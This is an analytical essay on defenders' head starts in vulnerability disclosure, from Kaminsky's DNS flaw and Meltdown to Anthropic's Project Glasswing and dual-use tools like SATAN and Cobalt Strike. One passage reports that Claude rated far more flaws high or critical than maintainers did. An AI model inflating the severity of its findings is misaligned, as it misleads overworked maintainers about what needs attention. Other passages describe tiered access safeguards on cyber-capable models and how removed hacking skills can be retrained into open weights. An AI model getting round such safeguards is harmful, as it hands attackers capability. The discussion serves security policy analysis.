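A patch shows attackers where to look, but defenders who find a flaw first can keep it secret until every affected company has a patch ready. In two famous cases, from 2008 and 2018, it is well documented when the secrecy began and ended, so we can compare the length of each head start with what defenders did during it.

### Kaminsky's DNS flaw

Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to send people to fake websites even when they typed the right address. The weakness was in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. A DNS server accepted the first reply that carried the same 16-bit number as its query, so a forger had a 1 in 65,536 chance with each guess. Engineers had considered this risk tolerable because after a failed attempt the server stored the true answer,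 often for a day, and the forger had to wait before trying again. Kaminsky removed the wait by making the server look up one nonexistent name after another in the same domain, which allowed a new round of guesses with each query. The attack took about ten seconds, and one correct guess could redirect the whole domain.

On March 31, engineers from the main makers of DNS software met secretly at Microsoft's headquarters, and 99 days later they released their patches together. Patched servers sent each question from a randomly chosen port, one of about 64,000 numbered channels, so a forger had to guess the port too. At the same rate of guessing, an attack that had taken ten seconds would now take about a week.

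Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate until he presented the flaw 29 days after the patch, but the secret lasted only 13 days. Thomas Dullien, a researcher with no inside knowledge, guessed most of it on his blog, and a security company that did know the details accidentally published a post confirming them. Exploits followed within two days. Among people who used Kaminsky's test page, the share relying on a vulnerable server was 86 percent in the first days after the patch and still 52 percent when the exploits came out.

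Vendors had a patch for Kaminsky's DNS attack ready in time, but about half of the people who tested their servers weren't protected. The patch has held up fairly well since, although it only gave attackers more to guess, by sending DNS queries from random ports. Within weeks, a Russian programmer, Evgeniy Polyakov, got past it in about ten hours using two machines on a very fast connection, and in 2020 academics found a way to work out the port first. A stronger remedy, which adds cryptographic signatures to DNS replies, has been available for the whole system since 2010, but most .com domains still don't use it. Daniel Bernstein had built random ports into his own DNS software years before Kaminsky found the attack, so the industry could have had the same protection without a secret meeting.

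### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors predict what a program will do next and start the work early. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the results, but traces remain in the processor's fast temporary memory, and another program can detect them by measuring how long it takes to read data. Meltdown used these traces to read memory that belonged to the operating system, including passwords. Spectre made other programs leak their own data.

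Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017. The companies planned to announce it on January 9, 2018, but had to do so six days early, after 216 days of secrecy. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders had noticed them rushing through a change that slowed computers down, without saying why.

The companies that knew about the flaws early had used the time to prepare. Apple had shipped protections against Meltdown in December, and Google had protected its cloud. Spectre was harder to fix, and Intel had to tell customers to stop installing its first updates because they made some machines restart unexpectedly. Smaller cloud companies and OpenBSD's developers learned of the flaws when the public did. So did the US government's computer emergency team, as Intel later told Congress.

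The secret was also less safe than it looked. Meltdown affected Intel processors going back to the mid-1990s, yet two other teams found it independently in the same year as Horn. Researchers who read the same papers and study the same part of a machine can find a twenty-year-old flaw at almost the same time, which is one way a long head start may end without warning.

Nobody has publicly documented a large attack that used either flaw. Perhaps the patches came in time, but it's at least as likely that criminals had easier ways to steal passwords. Researchers kept finding variants for years, so defenders kept adding protection against attacks that hardly anybody seems to have made, and many of the fixes slowed computers down.

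### DARPA's contests

Kaminsky and Horn each had a head start on one flaw, while the Pentagon's DARPA tried to give defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws automatically. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in August 2016, seven machines competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, patch its own copies and attack the others'. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won $2 million with 270,042 points, ahead of Xandra with 262,036 and Mechanical Phish with 254,452. Mayhem had malfunctioned partway through, and its score was only 14 percent higher than the last-place machine's 236,248. Mayhem then competed against 14 human teams and came last.

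The contest programs ran on an operating system that offered seven basic services, compared with several hundred in Linux. ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a commercial product, which the US military bought. Automatic fuzzing spread widely in the following years, but automatic patching didn't. Defenders had a working prototype about ten years before Mythos Preview, but most of the software industry found no way to use it.

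DARPA's second attempt, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and tested systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real open-source programs. In the final, DARPA planted 70 flaws. The seven systems together found 54 (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent), up from 37 and 25 percent in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted and patched 11 of them. The average task cost about $152. Team Atlanta, a group led from Georgia Tech, won $4 million with 393 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219 and Theori with 211.

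The finalists had to publish their systems as open source, and DARPA offered another $1.4 million to get the technology into critical software. It may be too soon to judge how much that achieved. In the contest, the systems patched about 80 percent of the planted flaws they found. A program checked the results, so nobody had to persuade an overworked volunteer that a flaw was real and its patch safe.

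### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with about 50 organizations. Besides the technology companies already mentioned, Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists JPMorganChase, Cisco, Broadcom and Nvidia. The partners searched their own code with Mythos Preview, while Anthropic searched open-source projects and reported what it found to the people who maintain them. The results of the two efforts look so different that they are best considered separately.

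In an update on May 22, Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Anthropic's scan covered more than 1,000 open-source projects and produced 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 were as severe as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

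Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number. Most projects were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw, some had probably patched flaws without announcing it, and the reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". According to the update, high and critical bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably leaves out bugs still unpatched, including those slowest to fix.

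Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release, and that Mythos wasn't really better than other models at finding flaws. The first complaint was fair, though early. The second is hard to avoid in any program like this, because publishing details of unpatched flaws would end the defenders' head start.

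Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organizations would join the project, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and health care. The company said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them, and hoped to create "a permanent advantage for defenders".

Four months later, on October 8, Anthropic (2026) was more sober, writing that partners had found many flaws, "but we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It announced a longer effort called the Cyber Mission, which would send engineers to work on site with operators of critical infrastructure. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) described this as a move beyond only giving defenders access to models.

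### Counting the fixes

The public can check only the open-source half of the project. Anthropic keeps a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report, with a hash for each one. The best-known analysis comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and stands to gain from being a widely quoted skeptic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used figures from November 2, when Anthropic had 37,966 findings and had listed 7,349 of them in the ledger. Of those listed, 217 were marked as fixed, 419 as withdrawn and about 1,654 as duplicates.

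Anthropic (2026) reported a higher count of patched flaws than VulnCheck did, with 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects and 629 patched. The 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that VulnCheck had quoted the ledger correctly but chosen the less favorable count.

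| Share fixed, out of | Using 217 | Using 629 |
|---|---|---|
| All 37,966 findings | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| The 7,349 listed in the ledger | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| The 5,276 left without duplicates and withdrawals | 4.1% | 11.9% |
| The 5,087 reported to maintainers | 4.3% | 12.4% |

Press reports have mixed up these totals. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) described the 4,866 reported flaws as almost 13 percent of 5,276, but they are 92 percent of that number and 13 percent of all findings.

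Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspicion the model produced, before anybody checked it. The total number of candidates is therefore an unfair denominator for judging maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't heard of, but it does show how far finding flaws has outpaced the steps that follow. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates, about 17 percent, and confirmed 94.2 percent of those as real.

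VulnCheck's one important mistake was to take the jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of its own findings, so the jump means that the company had counted many flaws twice. An earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gives better evidence for VulnCheck's worry. It identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

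Anthropic has reported flaws faster than maintainers have patched them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects as of May 22, and The Hacker News (2026) put the number patched at 97. By November 2, Anthropic had reported another 3,491 and maintainers had patched another 532, so more than six new reports arrived for each flaw patched. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 still open, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

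So many reports remained open only partly because many were recent and some will turn out to be wrong or trivial. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have patched only 39 percent of those early reports after more than five months, although the 90-day period had ended in August. The true share could be higher, because some of the early reports were unvetted and Anthropic may still be missing patches that projects released quietly.

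### What the ledger leaves out

The ledger doesn't include the partners' fixes to their own software. When Microsoft or Cisco finds and patches a flaw in its own product, the public may never learn that an AI model was involved. Mozilla is unusual in having published how many Firefox flaws it fixed this way.

Some of Anthropic's partners told Anthropic they had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams as Glasswing Finds* (2026), compared with 5,500 verified through open-source scanning by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were of high or critical severity. Anthropic expected the real effect to be at least five times larger because many partners didn't take part in the survey.

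If those figures are right, the critics have been judging the project by about 4 percent of its verified flaws. But the other 96 percent come from a survey by Anthropic, whose model found them. Verified flaws also aren't necessarily fixed, and Anthropic didn't report how many the partners had patched. That number would show whether they had turned their head start into protection.

Some indirect evidence suggests that they did better than the volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses in the spring, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by then. Anthropic attributes the difference to those companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on a careful exchange of private reports. The tool used a weaker model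 than Mythos Preview, so the number of flaws patched seems to depend more on who owns the code than on which model finds them.

### The view from curl

The missing labor consists of checking reports, as Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl shows. The Mythos scan in May reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of checking, Stenberg's team judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug, which left the single low-severity flaw mentioned earlier. Anthropic's free scanner later sent 45 reports, of which VulnCheck counted 34 as published. Curl had decided that 19 of those 34 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

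These numbers measure something different from the 94.2 percent rate of valid findings. The outside firms check whether a bug is real. A maintainer also has to decide whether an attacker could reach it, whether somebody has already reported it, and whether it violates one of the software's guarantees. Anthropic counts a bug as valid even if the maintainer has a good reason not to fix it. The scanner also sends its reports without outside review.

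Claude also tends to overstate how severe flaws are. In Garrity's September count of flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. If nearly every report is rated urgent, a maintainer with little time can't tell which to read first.

Anthropic introduced the scanner because it did not have enough reviewers. It had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Sending reports straight to maintainers gets them out sooner, but unpaid project volunteers now have to check them.

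Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning service and takes the opposite approach. His team checks each finding and attaches a demonstration before sending it to maintainers. The team has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 percent of them. He is promoting his own service, and these projects, which get an average of eight reports each, are under far less strain than curl. Still, his results suggest that maintainers fix flaws when the reports are few and well prepared.

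Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of what the project called an "avalanche" of reports. This saves the maintainers from handling each one in secret. But attackers can now read about those flaws on the same day the maintainers do, so defenders no longer get a head start on most of the flaws an AI scanner finds in curl.

### Why so few of the flaws led to attacks

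Attackers have used very few of the flaws that AI has found. In the first half of 2026, Garrity counted 1,061 published vulnerabilities discovered with AI's help and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, compared with about 1.4 percent of all vulnerabilities. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the CVE catalog to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them.

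A supporter of Glasswing can read this as a success in which defenders found and patched the flaws before attackers could use them. Garrity is skeptical of the project, but he thinks giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. The few flaws that attackers did use fit this reading. Both of Anthropic's were in software that people run on their own servers (the Ghost publishing system and the Rejetto file server), which stays vulnerable until an administrator installs the patch.

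Or attackers may not have needed these flaws. They could use stolen passwords, old unpatched flaws, and people willing to open an attachment. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* argues that AI's urgent effect is to make existing attack methods faster and cheaper, and that defenders who prepare for AI-made zero-days may be preparing "for the wrong fight". If so, patching thousands of obscure flaws has so far prevented few attacks, though it may prevent more if attackers run out of easier options.

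The exploitation rate can't settle this, because with only 14 cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2 percent. The comparison is also uneven, since the general rate includes old flaws that attackers have only just begun to use, while most of the AI-found ones are new. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public. If defenders had fixed the dangerous flaws in time, the AI-found ones ought to show a lower rate than the rest, but in these figures they don't.

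A better test would track the same flaws on machines that update automatically and machines that don't. If attackers exploit the flaws only on the machines that don't, the patches are preventing attacks. If they exploit them on neither, they probably weren't interested in those flaws. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for the Glasswing flaws.

### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic's lead ended at different times for different tasks, and for one of them it may never have existed. Within days of the April announcement, AISLE, a startup that also uses AI to find flaws, gave small, cheap models some of the code in which Mythos Preview had found flaws. All eight models it tested recognized the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including an open-weight model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

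But AISLE had already isolated the right piece of code. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, one of them flawed, and a small model always recognizes the flaw but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Someone who used it to search the whole program would get about 5,000 false alarms along with the real flaw. AISLE showed that recognizing such a flaw takes less intelligence than many readers of the announcement had assumed, but not that small models could have found it unaided. A good system around the model might make up much of the difference.

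The PaperCut campaign showed that by August 31, 146 days after the Glasswing launch, an attacker with an open-weight model could turn a vendor's patch into a mass break-in. On November 4, 211 days after the launch, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web had reported in October that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing material back in.

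One test score doesn't prove that Kimi can search a large program as well as Mythos Preview did in April, but the timing matches a spring estimate in IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, which put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and in August it joined OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 others in an open letter warning that time to prepare was running out (Sabin 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*).

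A reasonable estimate of H, the head start, is therefore five to seven months. After almost seven months, the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned had patched about an eighth of the findings they had received, so for them c, the time needed to turn findings into patches, is clearly longer than H. Some Glasswing partners probably finished much of their work in time, at least for flaws that Mythos Preview could find.

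The lead also renews with each generation of models. According to IAPS, the British government thinks AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. If that's right and open-weight models stay seven months behind, defenders with the newest models will always have about 3.4 times the capability that anyone can download. They can use each new generation to find flaws before attackers' tools catch up. But the flaws they find and don't fix accumulate, and seven months later anyone with an open-weight model can find them too.

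### Keeping access restricted

Restricted access was supposed to preserve the defenders' lead. Since April, Anthropic has stopped relying mainly on keeping its strongest models from the public. According to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available models refuse most cybersecurity work, and professionals can apply to have some restrictions lifted. The lowest of three tiers of access covers defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking flaws. The next adds authorized attacks on a client's systems, and the highest, with the fewest safeguards, is for a small number of organizations that test safety systems.

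Anthropic tried the tiers on 50 tasks from a security test called CyScenarioBench. Without special access, the safeguards blocked its model Claude Opus 5.5 on every task at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, they still stopped 46 of the 50. In the middle tier they stopped none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. So most of the protection depends on whether Anthropic approves the right people for the middle tier. A company approved only for defense may find much useful work still blocked.

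OpenAI said in April that it would extend its broader program, Trusted Access for Cyber, to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Wider access protects more people but also gives dishonest applicants more chances to get in. Neither company has published how many applicants it wrongly rejected or approved, so it is hard to say which chose better.

### Forecasts from before the trial

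Several research groups had tried to predict how such a head start would turn out. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used simple mathematical models to compare kinds of progress. They found that getting better at finding flaws could help attackers more than defenders, and that automating the writing of exploits helped attackers more than automating the writing of patches helped defenders. Installing patches faster could matter more than either.

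Lohn and Jackson's forecast was a good one. Glasswing helped defenders enormously in finding flaws and somewhat in writing patches, but it did little to get patches installed, the step they thought most valuable. The forecast isn't fully confirmed, because attackers haven't yet made much visible use of the flaws that models find.

Lohn's later CSET report (2025) reviewed the many ways AI could change the balance and argued that no single trend would decide it. Defenders can influence the outcome by choosing what to build and adopt. Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was more worried in *Tipping the Scales* (2025). Withers thought AI had mostly helped defenders until then, but that the newest models could shift the balance toward attackers if defenders didn't prepare. IAPS argues that attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles, which is a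 reason to expect such a shift. A criminal can try a new agent the day it comes out, while a hospital first has to consult its lawyers, suppliers and on-call staff.

None of these groups argues that defenders should do without AI. They disagree mostly about how much it does by itself, and the Glasswing figures support the pessimists. The model found 38,000 possible flaws, but maintainers have only about as much time as before to deal with them.

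### Who was left behind

The head start protected organizations roughly in proportion to how much control they had over their software. Cloudflare can fix a flaw on its servers and protect its customers the same day. A company with its own programmers can patch its code without waiting for a volunteer.

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, or at most one for every thousand in that estimate. One reason to start with them was that, for most partners, Anthropic thought a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Another was that when Microsoft fixes a flaw, the fix protects everyone who installs the update. But the organizations slowest to install updates are protected last.

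Small open-source projects are in a similar position. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the free service as built for projects "already able to keep up" with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, because a flood of unchecked reports would only hurt a project that was already behind, but it also means the fast track isn't for the projects with the least help.

A finished patch may still take a long time to reach the devices that need it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine. The maintainers fixed it. Anthropic counts such a flaw as patched once the fix is released, and notes that this doesn't guarantee people have installed it. Every company that built wolfSSL into a router or a camera has to issue its own update, and some of those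 companies have probably stopped supporting the device or gone out of business.

Power and water systems are even harder to defend. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, quotes a description of them as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". A water utility may have to shut down a pump to update a controller it depends on, and its only technician may also look after everything else. Anthropic is now offering such operators engineers as well as models, though adding engineers is much harder than running more copies of a model.

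## When defensive tools help attackers or cause harm

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Thirty years earlier, security researchers argued about the same problem with a much simpler program. The side-effects premise is that building a defense first does not add more danger than it removes. This premise can fail because attackers may use the defense themselves or break in through it, and because the defense sometimes does damage with no attacker involved.

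### The dispute over SATAN

In 1993, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema published a paper advising administrators to protect their systems by trying to break into them. It mentioned a program they were still writing, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN. The program contacted each computer on a network, identified the services it was running, such as email or file sharing, and checked them against a list of known weaknesses, without breaking in. It then explained each problem and how to fix it. Farmer and Venema planned to release it free to everyone in April 1995.

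Newspapers expected the release of SATAN to do serious harm. In *Quotes about SATAN*, a collection on the website of SATAN's creators, the *Oakland Tribune* compares it to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses", and the *San Jose Mercury* compares it to distributing rocket launchers through schools and libraries. *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) reports that a prominent internet figure said Farmer "ought to be shot". But Brown pointed out that other people had already published every flaw SATAN looked for. The information had been hard to find and collect, and now anyone who could run the program would have it.

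The CERT Coordination Center (1995), the response center at Carnegie Mellon, thought SATAN would increase the danger to sites that hadn't fixed their flaws. The flaws weren't new, but SATAN made them easy to find. The center also expected people to modify SATAN, perhaps by adding code for breaking in. It had examined an early copy, so it could tell administrators which weaknesses to fix before the release.

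Farmer had recently become head of security at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. He told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that the company gave him three options: shelving SATAN, turning it into a product or releasing it only to the company's customers. Farmer refused all three and left. The third would have been an early form of differential access.

The records don't show the expected wave of attacks. Incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center rose 75 percent in 1994, from 1,334 to 2,341, but only 3 percent in 1995, to 2,412. Howard (1998) reconstructed the incidents from the center's files in *Security Incidents on the Internet* and found a slight fall in 1995, after yearly growth of 41 to 62 percent.

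The slowdown doesn't prove that SATAN was harmless. The center thought victims were reporting more incidents to other response teams or handling them on their own, and that its staff had become better at recognizing when several reports described one incident. Howard found scanners of any kind in just 2.6 percent of incidents from 1989 to 1995, but only 18 percent of the records mentioned any tool, and about one in seven of those mentioned a scanner. Richard Pethia, who managed the center, told a Senate subcommittee in 1996 that even "technically naive" intruders could now scan the internet for particular flaws. Scanners therefore probably helped some attackers, though not on the scale the newspapers had predicted.

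Many of those attackers could have managed without SATAN. *Summary* (1995), from a mailing list for system administrators, reproduces a message from the month before the release, which pointed out that a similar program, the Internet Security Scanner, had been public for two years and that old copies of SATAN were already circulating among hackers. SATAN's release therefore probably didn't give attackers this ability much sooner, so s in the earlier inequality was close to zero.

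The gain for defenders is harder to estimate. Farmer (1996), in *Conclusions and Recommendations*, reported a survey of 1,734 computers at banks, newspapers and other prominent sites, 20 months after SATAN came out. About 65 percent had significant weaknesses, compared with 33 percent of a random group, and nearly a third were wide open to attack. Farmer called these figures upper limits. Without a similar survey from before the release, nobody can tell whether SATAN had improved security, but most of these sites had clearly not fixed such problems despite free advice on how to do so.

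Farmer also found a flaw that could crash White House computers within seconds. He told Grimes (2005), in *Dan Farmer*, that he tried several times to alert the White House but never got an answer. When he told Congress the story, nobody asked what the flaw was. Farmer thought the uproar over SATAN had at least made administrators realize they needed security products, so the publicity may have done more good than the program.

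### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

Unlike SATAN, Metasploit, a free toolkit that the programmer HD Moore released in 2003, could also break into systems. It collected exploits in a common format, so a tester could try one on a system to see whether it was vulnerable. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product from 2012, covers the next stage of an attack. It lets a tester control computers inside a company's network, as an intruder would, to see whether the company's staff notice.

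Criminals and spies adopted both Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, which were made for security testing. In 2020, the security company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers that attackers were using to control hacked computers. According to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, 1,441 of these ran Cobalt Strike and 1,122 ran Metasploit, together about a quarter of the total. Recorded Future's *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* counted only copies of Cobalt Strike with recognizable default settings, so it missed attackers who had changed them. It may also have included some servers that belonged to legitimate testers.

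Cobalt Strike's makers checked their customers before selling to them, but criminals cracked older copies and passed them around. In 2021, attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service. According to Microsoft, they took over more than 80 percent of its computer system, and criminals tried to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with cracked copies in two years. Malware families associated with cracked copies were used in more than 68 ransomware attacks on health care organizations in over 19 countries, according to TechTarget (2025).

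Fortra bought Cobalt Strike in 2020 and later went to court together with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that health care organizations use to share security information. SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) reported that a court order allowed them to seize internet domains that criminals used with the tool. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) announced that the number of unauthorized copies in use had fallen by 80 percent.

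Other figures make the campaign look less successful. Recorded Future (2025) found that Cobalt Strike accounted for two-thirds of the control servers for tools of this kind in 2024, and Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* still called it dominant. That doesn't necessarily contradict Fortra. If one tool has 1,000 servers and all its rivals together have 100, it can lose 80 percent of its servers and still have two-thirds of the total.

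Attackers could also use other tools. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) counted 14,952 servers controlling hacked computers, down 30 percent. But Sliver, another testing tool, rose 58 percent and took first place from Cobalt Strike, so some attackers seem to have switched to it. Sliver is free and open source, so its makers can't go to court over pirated copies as Fortra did.

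Criminals would have had something like Cobalt Strike anyway, since gangs had been writing and renting out remote-control programs for years. Pirating the professional product saved them that work. It also made it harder for investigators to work out who was behind an attack, because many gangs were using the same tool. But defenders could study that tool too, and Recorded Future found more than a thousand Cobalt Strike servers because their owners hadn't changed the default settings. The gangs might have been harder to detect if each had written its own program.

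The crackdown is the closest thing to an experiment on how much the tool mattered to criminals, but its effect is hard to isolate. Chainalysis found that ransom payments fell by about a third in 2024, but that year police also disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware gangs, and more victims refused to pay.

Testing can show a company how weak its defenses are. When Farmer worked at Sun Microsystems in the early 1990s, he got permission to break into its executives' computers over a winter vacation. He got into the computers of the chief executive and 49 of the 50 vice presidents, and the remaining vice president had apparently turned his off. But nobody seems to have compared break-ins at companies that test themselves with break-ins at similar companies that don't, so the benefit of these tools is as uncertain as their harm.

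Foster Nethercott, who teaches a course on the subject, argues in The Hacker News' *Offensive AI* that defenders must now develop AI attack tools because nobody can defend against a threat they don't understand. This is a good argument for testing with such tools, but defenders can study a tool without giving everyone a copy. Keeping it from criminals is difficult. Cobalt Strike leaked despite checks on customers, the NSA lost the exploit that WannaCry used, and the PaperCut attacker needed only a publicly available coding agent and model.

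### Breaking in through the defense

SATAN also had a flaw. CERT Coordination Center's *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995) warned that version 1.0 could make the computer running it vulnerable, and Farmer and Venema fixed the problem in version 1.1. The rival Internet Security Scanner grew into a company, Internet Security Systems, whose products had a much more serious flaw.

These products inspected incoming traffic for signs of attack, and the part that read messages from a chat program contained a memory error. In March 2004, about a day after the flaw became public, somebody released a worm called Witty that exploited it. A single message was enough to take over a computer, because the software had to read the message to judge whether it was dangerous. Witty alternated between spreading and overwriting random parts of the disk until the machine crashed.

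Colleen Shannon and David Moore, who reconstructed the outbreak, estimated that the Witty worm had infected about 12,000 computers, most of them within 45 minutes. The worm could infect only computers that had security software installed.

Using an uncommon product didn't protect Witty's victims either. The worm sent messages to random internet addresses, out of about 4.3 billion, and each message had roughly a 1 in 360,000 chance of reaching a vulnerable machine. An infected computer that sent 1,000 messages a second would still find a new victim about every six minutes.

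Attackers still target security products. Google found 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). Of these, 43 were in technology made for businesses and other large organizations, and about half of those, or nearly a quarter of the total, were in security and networking appliances. Chinese espionage groups often used such devices to keep long-term access to a network.

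These appliances are hard to monitor, face the internet, and handle traffic for the whole organization. The category also includes routers and other non-security equipment, so Google's figures don't show exactly how many attackers came in through a defensive tool. The figures also don't show that companies should remove their firewalls, because nobody counts the break-ins that appliances prevent. An appliance that let in one spy may also have blocked thousands of cruder attacks.

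### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file that described new kinds of suspicious behavior. The file required CrowdStrike's program to check 21 values, but the program had only 20, so it read past the end of the list in memory. Because the program ran deep inside Windows, its failure crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed about 8.5 million machines.

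Many of the computers crashed every time they restarted, before they could receive a fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. That is more than half of the White House official's estimate for NotPetya, though most companies recovered from CrowdStrike's mistake within days and didn't lose their files.

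CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, but it sent files like this one to everyone at once because information about new attacks is most useful immediately. If it had first sent the file to 1 percent of its customers' machines and watched them for 78 minutes, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and the other customers would have waited that long for protection against the latest attacks. The delay would matter against a worm as fast as Slammer, but few attacks spread that quickly. CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages too.

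### Repairing other people's computers

Reaper, one of the first security programs, moved between computers by itself. It followed and deleted Creeper, an experimental program written in 1971 by Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company BBN. Creeper traveled around the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and displayed the message "I'm the Creeper: catch me if you can." The Hacker News attributes Reaper to Ray Tomlinson, the inventor of email, but calls this unconfirmed. Reaper isn't known to have caused any trouble, but the ARPANET then had very few computers, and many of the people who ran them knew one another.

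In August 2003, a week after the Blaster worm appeared, somebody released a worm called Welchia that entered Windows computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It was programmed to delete itself the following year. But each copy searched for more computers to repair by sending messages to huge numbers of addresses, and the traffic overloaded networks. Welchia disrupted check-in at Air Canada and the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

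The more computers a program like Welchia repairs, the more traffic it creates. If 100,000 repaired machines each send 100 messages a second, the network has to carry 10 million unrequested messages a second. The owners also can't choose when their computers restart, or stop the program if it damages something.

American courts have allowed a more cautious approach since 2021. Early that year, hackers broke into thousands of organizations through flaws in Microsoft's email server software and left small back doors. In April, a federal court in Texas let the FBI remove back doors from hundreds of servers whose owners hadn't removed them. The FBI sent each back door a command to delete itself. It didn't patch the servers or look for other malware, and it tried to notify the owners.

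Later operations reached more machines. In August 2023, the FBI and foreign police took control of Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers, and used its own servers to send a program that removed the malware. By January 2025, the FBI had removed PlugX, a spying program, from 4,258 American computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had discovered that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, which the FBI tested before using.

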